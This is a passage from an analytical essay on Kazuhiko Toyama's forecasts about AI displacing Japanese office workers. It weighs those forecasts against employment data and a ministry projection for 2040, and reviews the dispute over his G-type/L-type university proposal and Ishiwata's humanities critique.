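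In *ＡＩと雇用（下） 業務高度化通じ競争力向上* (2019), the labour economist Yamamoto reached almost the opposite conclusion from Toyama about who was at risk. Yamamoto argued that Japan's office generalists were well placed because they were used to changing tasks, so a company could give the routine part of their jobs to AI and move them to harder problems. Workers on irregular contracts looked more vulnerable, since routine tasks weighed about 25 percent more heavily in their jobs. This is a serious objection to Toyama, but it holds only if the company has enough harder problems for the generalists to work on.

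### From a warning to "disappearance"

In 2017 Toyama warned that graduates might find their skills unwanted. In his October 2024 book, 『ホワイトカラー消滅』 ("The Disappearance of the White-Collar Worker"), he tells office workers where to go instead. The newspaper 新京报 published an extract from the Chinese translation, *日本传统白领工作正在消失？* (2026). In the extract, Toyama argues that Japan has no future unless its essential workers, such as carers, drivers and shop staff, become two, three or even four times as productive.

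Toyama calls those who manage this "advanced" essential workers, and gives doctors and pilots as examples. He adds that some skilled builders already earn more than 50,000 yen a day, or about 13 million yen a year for a five-day week. These examples make his argument look stronger than it is. Doctors and pilots train for years and need a licence, which limits their numbers and supports their pay, while a care worker with a better app has neither the long training nor the licence. Toyama also names low barriers to entry as one reason essential work pays badly.

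According to *AI冲击下全球职场重新分工* (2026), a promotional article by the book's Chinese publisher, office workers can escape the threat from AI by becoming either managers who make real business decisions or advanced workers on the front line. The book cites a Mitsubishi Research Institute forecast that Japan will have 1.8 million surplus clerical workers by 2040.

Within months, Toyama thought the change was coming faster. After the Chinese model DeepSeek and the research tool Deep Research appeared, he sent a written opinion, *報告書（素案）に対する意見について*, to a labour ministry panel on which he sat. He wrote that sales administration, research and planning would need at most half their present office staff, and probably about a quarter. He expected AI to assist people who work away from a desk, not replace them, and thought a broad middle class could return only through such work.

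Toyama's evidence was his own group's heavy use of AI and a consensus among the AI researcher Yutaka Matsuo and young technology executives at a meeting in the prime minister's office. These people know the tools well, but they are not typical employers. In a company that has never organised its files, people may keep doing tasks for years that AI can do in a consultancy.

By February 2026 Toyama had a more general explanation, which applies the smile curve to thinking. He argued that value shifts toward people who set a direction when nobody knows the right answer and experts who decide and act on site, and away from the people in between, who pass on and tidy up information. This account describes many office jobs well, but it leaves a practical problem, because junior staff have usually learned to make decisions by first doing the work in the middle.

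### Jobs now and in 2040

Japan currently seems to have the labour shortage Toyama describes, with no sign yet of mass unemployment. In October 2026, 69.0 million people had jobs, the most since comparable records began in 1953 (日本時事新聞, *就業者6900万人、1953年以降で最多 10月の完全失業率は2.4％で前月と同じ*, 2026). Unemployment was 2.4 percent, and there were 119 openings for every 100 job seekers (Xinhua, *Japan's jobless rate unchanged at 2.4 pct in Oct*, 2026).

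These totals do not separate clerks from other workers, so growth elsewhere could hide a fall in office jobs. Openings grew fastest in information and communications, by 15.5 percent, which seems at odds with Toyama's suspicion that digital specialists will be the first to go. Even in this market, the number of people out of work for a year or more rose to 590,000 in the third quarter, 日本時事新聞 reported in *非正規を選んだ理由「都合のよい時間に」が791万人 失業1年以上は59万人に増加 7〜9月期* (2026).

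The economy ministry's *2040年の就業構造推計（改訂版）と人材需給ミスマッチを踏まえた取組について* (2026) is the best official test for the longer term. It compares the workers employers will want in 2040 with those likely to be available if past trends in education and occupation continue.

| Millions of people | Employed in 2022 | Wanted in 2040 | Available in 2040 | Surplus or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 14.55 | 10.39 | 14.76 | +4.37 |
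| On-site workers | 36.37 | 32.83 | 30.23 | −2.60 |
| Factory production workers (part of on-site) | 8.35 | 7.31 | 5.25 | −2.06 |
| Professional and technical workers | 12.88 | 18.67 | 16.86 | −1.81 |
| Specialists who put AI and robots to use (part of professional) | 2.36 | 7.82 | 4.43 | −3.39 |

The projection strongly supports Toyama's view of office work. Its clerical surplus is more than twice the figure in his 2024 book. The ministry expects greater Tokyo to have 1.93 million more workers than jobs overall, with clerical workers accounting for much of the excess. In a scenario where generative AI and robots advance faster, employers want only 6.8 million clerical workers, less than half the number in 2022. That is close to the halving in Toyama's written opinion, though the ministry's figure covers all clerical work and is for 2040.

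The ministry's projection gives much less support to his account of where the other jobs will be. Most of the on-site shortage is in factories, which he expected to need no workers. Transport would have 260,000 more on-site workers than it needs, and hotels and restaurants 120,000 more, although these are the sort of local services he wants office workers to join. A clerk who took his advice and retrained as a driver might therefore move from one surplus to another. Farming, construction and retail would still be short of workers, but the largest shortage of all would be of specialists who apply AI and robots. Toyama could reply that a lack of factory workers is a good reason to build factories that don't need them, and the ministry does assume that domestic investment grows strongly and industrial policy succeeds.

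The ministry also doesn't expect a large shortage overall. It projects about 63 million workers for about 63 million jobs in 2040, partly because AI, robots and better training save the work of some 2 million people. Hoshino estimates that without AI, Japan would be short of 15.7 million workers in 2050 compared with 2025. If both software AI and physical AI spread widely, it would have 13.4 million too many, and farming, haulage and some factory work would move from shortage to surplus. Toyama wants Japanese companies to lead in physical AI, but he also treats the labour shortage as permanent when he argues that automation is safe for workers. If physical AI spreads as widely as in Hoshino's scenario, that shortage ends and the trade-off between productivity and jobs returns.

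## How was the book received?

Published reviews of the book are hard to find, but that doesn't show whether it did well or badly. The fullest response is a March 2018 paper by Ishiwata, a part-time lecturer at Shukutoku University, in the university's welfare-research bulletin. Ishiwata wanted to understand how people come to think they can do without the humanities, a term Ishiwata uses broadly to include the liberal arts and social sciences. The paper does not assess whether Toyama was right about AI or Japanese manufacturers, presumably the claims most buyers cared about.

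Ishiwata chose to criticize Toyama partly because of his influence in business and government, and partly because Toyama had already said publicly that most university teaching should become practical. The quarrel over that view was more than three years old by then, and Ishiwata's criticism is hard to understand without knowing about it.

### The quarrel over universities

In September 2014 Japan's education ministry set up a panel to plan a new kind of college for practical vocational education. Toyama proposed to the panel that most universities should teach practical skills. Under his proposal, a few "G-type" universities would prepare people to compete worldwide, and the many "L-type" universities would prepare people for local work. The debate that followed used his labels.

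Toyama recommended that students learn bookkeeping and get bus licences instead of studying Shakespeare. His proposal would also have had law students give up constitutional and criminal law, and engineering students give up mechanics and fluid dynamics. He was attacking academic theory in general, not only the humanities.

The economist Takenori Inoki criticised the ministry's own plan in *高等教育における職業教育重視を考える* (2015). One of the plan's principles was that courses should follow industry's demand for workers as closely as possible. To Inoki this looked like an attempt to combine a training centre with a staffing agency. Another problem is practical, since demand can change before the students graduate.

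An article in リクルート カレッジマネジメント (2016), a magazine about running universities, made a different objection. It argued that Japanese employers hire graduates for their potential, whereas European employers hire them for their skills. Schools, employers and families in any country have adjusted to one another over a long time, so the article compared importing one part of a foreign system to transplanting an organ into a patient with the wrong blood type. It concluded that Japan needed ordinary, achievable reforms and that the fuss over G-type and L-type was unnecessary.

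That is a good argument about large companies, which hire graduates and train them for decades, but it is weaker for the employers Toyama had in mind, who hire people for particular jobs. He complained in his 2018 lecture that Japanese education is still based on the assumption that it produces generalists for lifetime employment. If he is right, the mismatch the article warned about already exists for anyone who goes to work in a hotel or a care home.

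Toyama answered his critics in a note dated 18 December 2015 about moving talented people out of Tokyo. He acknowledged that the G-type and L-type idea had angered many academics, but said his real aim was to give Japan several measures of "first-rate" and "higher". He argued that exam scores had become the only measure, with the University of Tokyo at the top. He pointed out that higher education before the war had several tracks, and that the craft culture of the Edo period recognised many kinds of excellence. He also wanted a break with the supremacy of academic work, and called for faster university reform to achieve it.

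The appeal to craftsmen is attractive but doesn't fit the 2014 list very well. A master carpenter spends many years on a difficult skill, but a student can get an estate agent's licence in much less time than a degree takes. To be first-rate in their own way, L-type universities would have needed difficult courses of their own.

The government eventually adopted a much milder policy. A 2017 article in the same magazine describes the ministry's plan for four-year "professional universities" and for junior colleges with two- or three-year courses. They were to teach creativity as well as practical skill, and the first could open in fiscal 2019. Toyama supported the policy but did not start it, since a government council had called for such institutions in July 2014, before the panel existed. Kaneko's *The Formulation of Professional and Vocational Universities* explains that the new institutions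 form a separate type within the university system. The ministry added them alongside the existing universities, whereas Toyama had wanted most of those universities converted.

Academics were also alarmed by a ten-page directive that the ministry sent to all 86 national universities on 8 June 2015. Its wording was ambiguous, but according to Kingston's *Japanese University Humanities and Social Sciences Programs Under Attack* (2015), it "apparently" asked them to abolish or reorganise their humanities and social science departments. The passage Ishiwata quotes refers to the falling number of 18-year-olds and the demand for workers, and mentions closing departments or moving them into fields that society needs more. After protests in Japan and abroad, the ministry had to explain itself, and according to Ishiwata the feared closures did not really happen.

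### Oki's objection

The historian Sayaka Oki replied to this line of criticism in a 2015 essay on bookkeeping and Shakespeare, which Ishiwata quotes at length. Oki objects that Toyama's plan accepts a division between an elite and everyone else, and that it treats society as merely the space in which companies operate. Not every economics student joins or starts a company, and people have intellectual interests unrelated to their jobs.

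Oki also argues that bookkeeping and presentation skills are tools people can use without questioning them, and that many such tools go back to ancient Greece or the Middle Ages, when scholars took religious and political authority for granted. Since the eighteenth century, Oki says, humanities scholars have absorbed the demands of the French Revolution and of anti-colonial struggles, and have refined methods of doubt, proof and interpretation that do not start from obedience to an authority or an employer. Reformers complain that the humanities ignore the needs of society, but Oki replies that criticism of patriarchy and colonialism was itself a response to what people in society needed.

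The historical argument seems to me the less convincing half, or at least it proves less than it needs to.

A bus driver who can read accounts can check whether the company could afford a raise, so a tool does not have to serve whoever paid for the training. The point about the elite is much stronger, and Toyama's writing supports it. In his 2015 book 『選択と捨象』 ("Selecting and Discarding"), which Ishiwata quotes in a note, he says that research with no economic benefit today or tomorrow is a job for the intellectual elite at the very best universities.

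### Ishiwata's argument

Ishiwata thinks defenders of the humanities have mostly been talking to each other. Some, like Shunya Yoshimi, argue that the humanities are useful over fifty or a hundred years because they help a society question its goals and form new ones. Others, like Natsumi Ikoma, refuse to argue about usefulness and say a university should set people free and teach them to look critically at society. Ishiwata sees some truth in both positions, but both depend on an audience that is willing to listen. If people have stopped listening, a better speech about the value of Shakespeare won't reach them, and may strike them as an elite telling them what to think.

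Minoru Iwasaki, whom Ishiwata cites, doesn't agree that people have lost interest. He saw students turn to classic texts after the 2011 earthquake because they wanted to stop and think. Ishiwata replies that such healthy demand would make the crisis hard to explain. This reply is a little hasty, since a ministry can cut a subject that students like.

Ishiwata studies Toyama as someone who has turned away from the humanities, and finds two reasons in Toyama's book for thinking them unnecessary. The first is that they do not make money, whereas Toyama values universities for helping companies innovate. The second is that they do not suit the lives people will lead, because neither a global engineer nor a local shopkeeper needs them.

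Ishiwata argues that both reasons rest on Toyama's assumption that the third phase of the digital revolution is already settled. In Toyama's view, it will bring more automation and divide people into global and local lives, and the only task left for companies, governments and individuals is to do well within it. For Ishiwata, the humanities start from the opposite idea, that people make the structure of society and can change it, so someone who takes that structure as given has no use for disciplines that ask whether it is fair.

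### Does the criticism hold?

Ishiwata's evidence about the humanities themselves is weak. The remark about money comes from pages 66–67, where Toyama attacks a plan for AI with emotions and a sense of humour. He wasn't discussing literature or philosophy. The complaint about an education that mass-produces white-collar workers comes from pages 228–229, where he criticises rote learning, which Oki would hardly defend either. If machines can calculate and memorise, schools have a good reason to spend more time on doubt and interpretation, though Toyama does not draw that conclusion.

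Toyama also praises Stanford and MIT on pages 185 and 186 for earning enough to support strong liberal arts. Ishiwata fairly calls this support secondary in Toyama's scheme, but that doesn't make it unnecessary. More recently, Hitachi's online magazine published a dialogue between Toyama and the writer Shu Yamaguchi under a headline claiming that animal spirits and the liberal arts are the key to the recovery of Japanese companies. The dialogue belongs to a series about the liberal arts in management, so the headline may reflect the theme of the series as much as Toyama's views. The dialogue also concerns people who run companies, whereas Oki's complaint was about everyone else.

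Ishiwata's claim that Toyama takes society as given is only partly right, because Toyama accepts some of it but wants to change much of the rest. The strongest evidence for the claim is the "one country, two systems" plan, in which Toyama accepts the split between global and local careers and designs pay and schooling around it. He doesn't ask who gets into the global group. His route into it includes an American secondary school, which few families can afford without a scholarship, so parents' income would partly determine who gets in, though he attributes this to talent.

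In his 2018 lecture, Toyama treated the loss of regional factories as something policy could not change, but he also called for a higher minimum wage and stricter labour rules, which are political choices about how an economy should work. Ishiwata could not have taken the lecture into account because the paper came out the same month.

The 2015 note was available, and it is harder to reconcile with Ishiwata's reading. In it, Toyama says talented people have been moving from the regions to Tokyo for 140 years, and he wants to reverse that flow. He calls Tokyo's leading companies a graveyard for talent and observes that hardly anyone at Stanford dreams of ending up in New York. He expects the change to take persistence, but he clearly thinks people can make it happen. Ishiwata analyzed only the 2017 book, for reasons of space, and said that Toyama's other works also needed study.

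One could also defend Toyama on the grounds that he wrote a management book. The head of a pump company cannot decide whether AI spreads, and is right to ask how the company should respond. This defence works for the chapters on business strategy but is weaker for those on schools and public research, where Toyama, who sat on government panels himself, is advising people who can change the rules.

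A narrower version of Ishiwata's criticism still holds, and a passage in the lecture shows it best. Toyama describes a revolt by "somewhere" people, who are rooted in one place, against "anywhere" people, who can live in any country. He says the "somewhere" people are the majority but the "anywhere" people dominate politics and the economy, and he mentions anger in the United States over globalisation and in Britain over the European Union. He warns that if nobody acts, the "somewhere" people will become "nowhere" people and the country will become unstable. He proposes making their lives more prosperous.

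By Toyama's own account, local people complain partly because others make the decisions, and a higher income does not solve that. He is willing to change wages, labour rules and even the pull of Tokyo, but he mostly decides for them what a good local life would be. He gives them little say in how far automation should go or who should benefit from it.

The curriculum Toyama proposed in 2014 would have made this worse, because most law students would have given up constitutional law, among other subjects. Workers need bargaining power to get a fair share of the gains from automation, and Article 28 of Japan's constitution guarantees their right to organise and bargain collectively.
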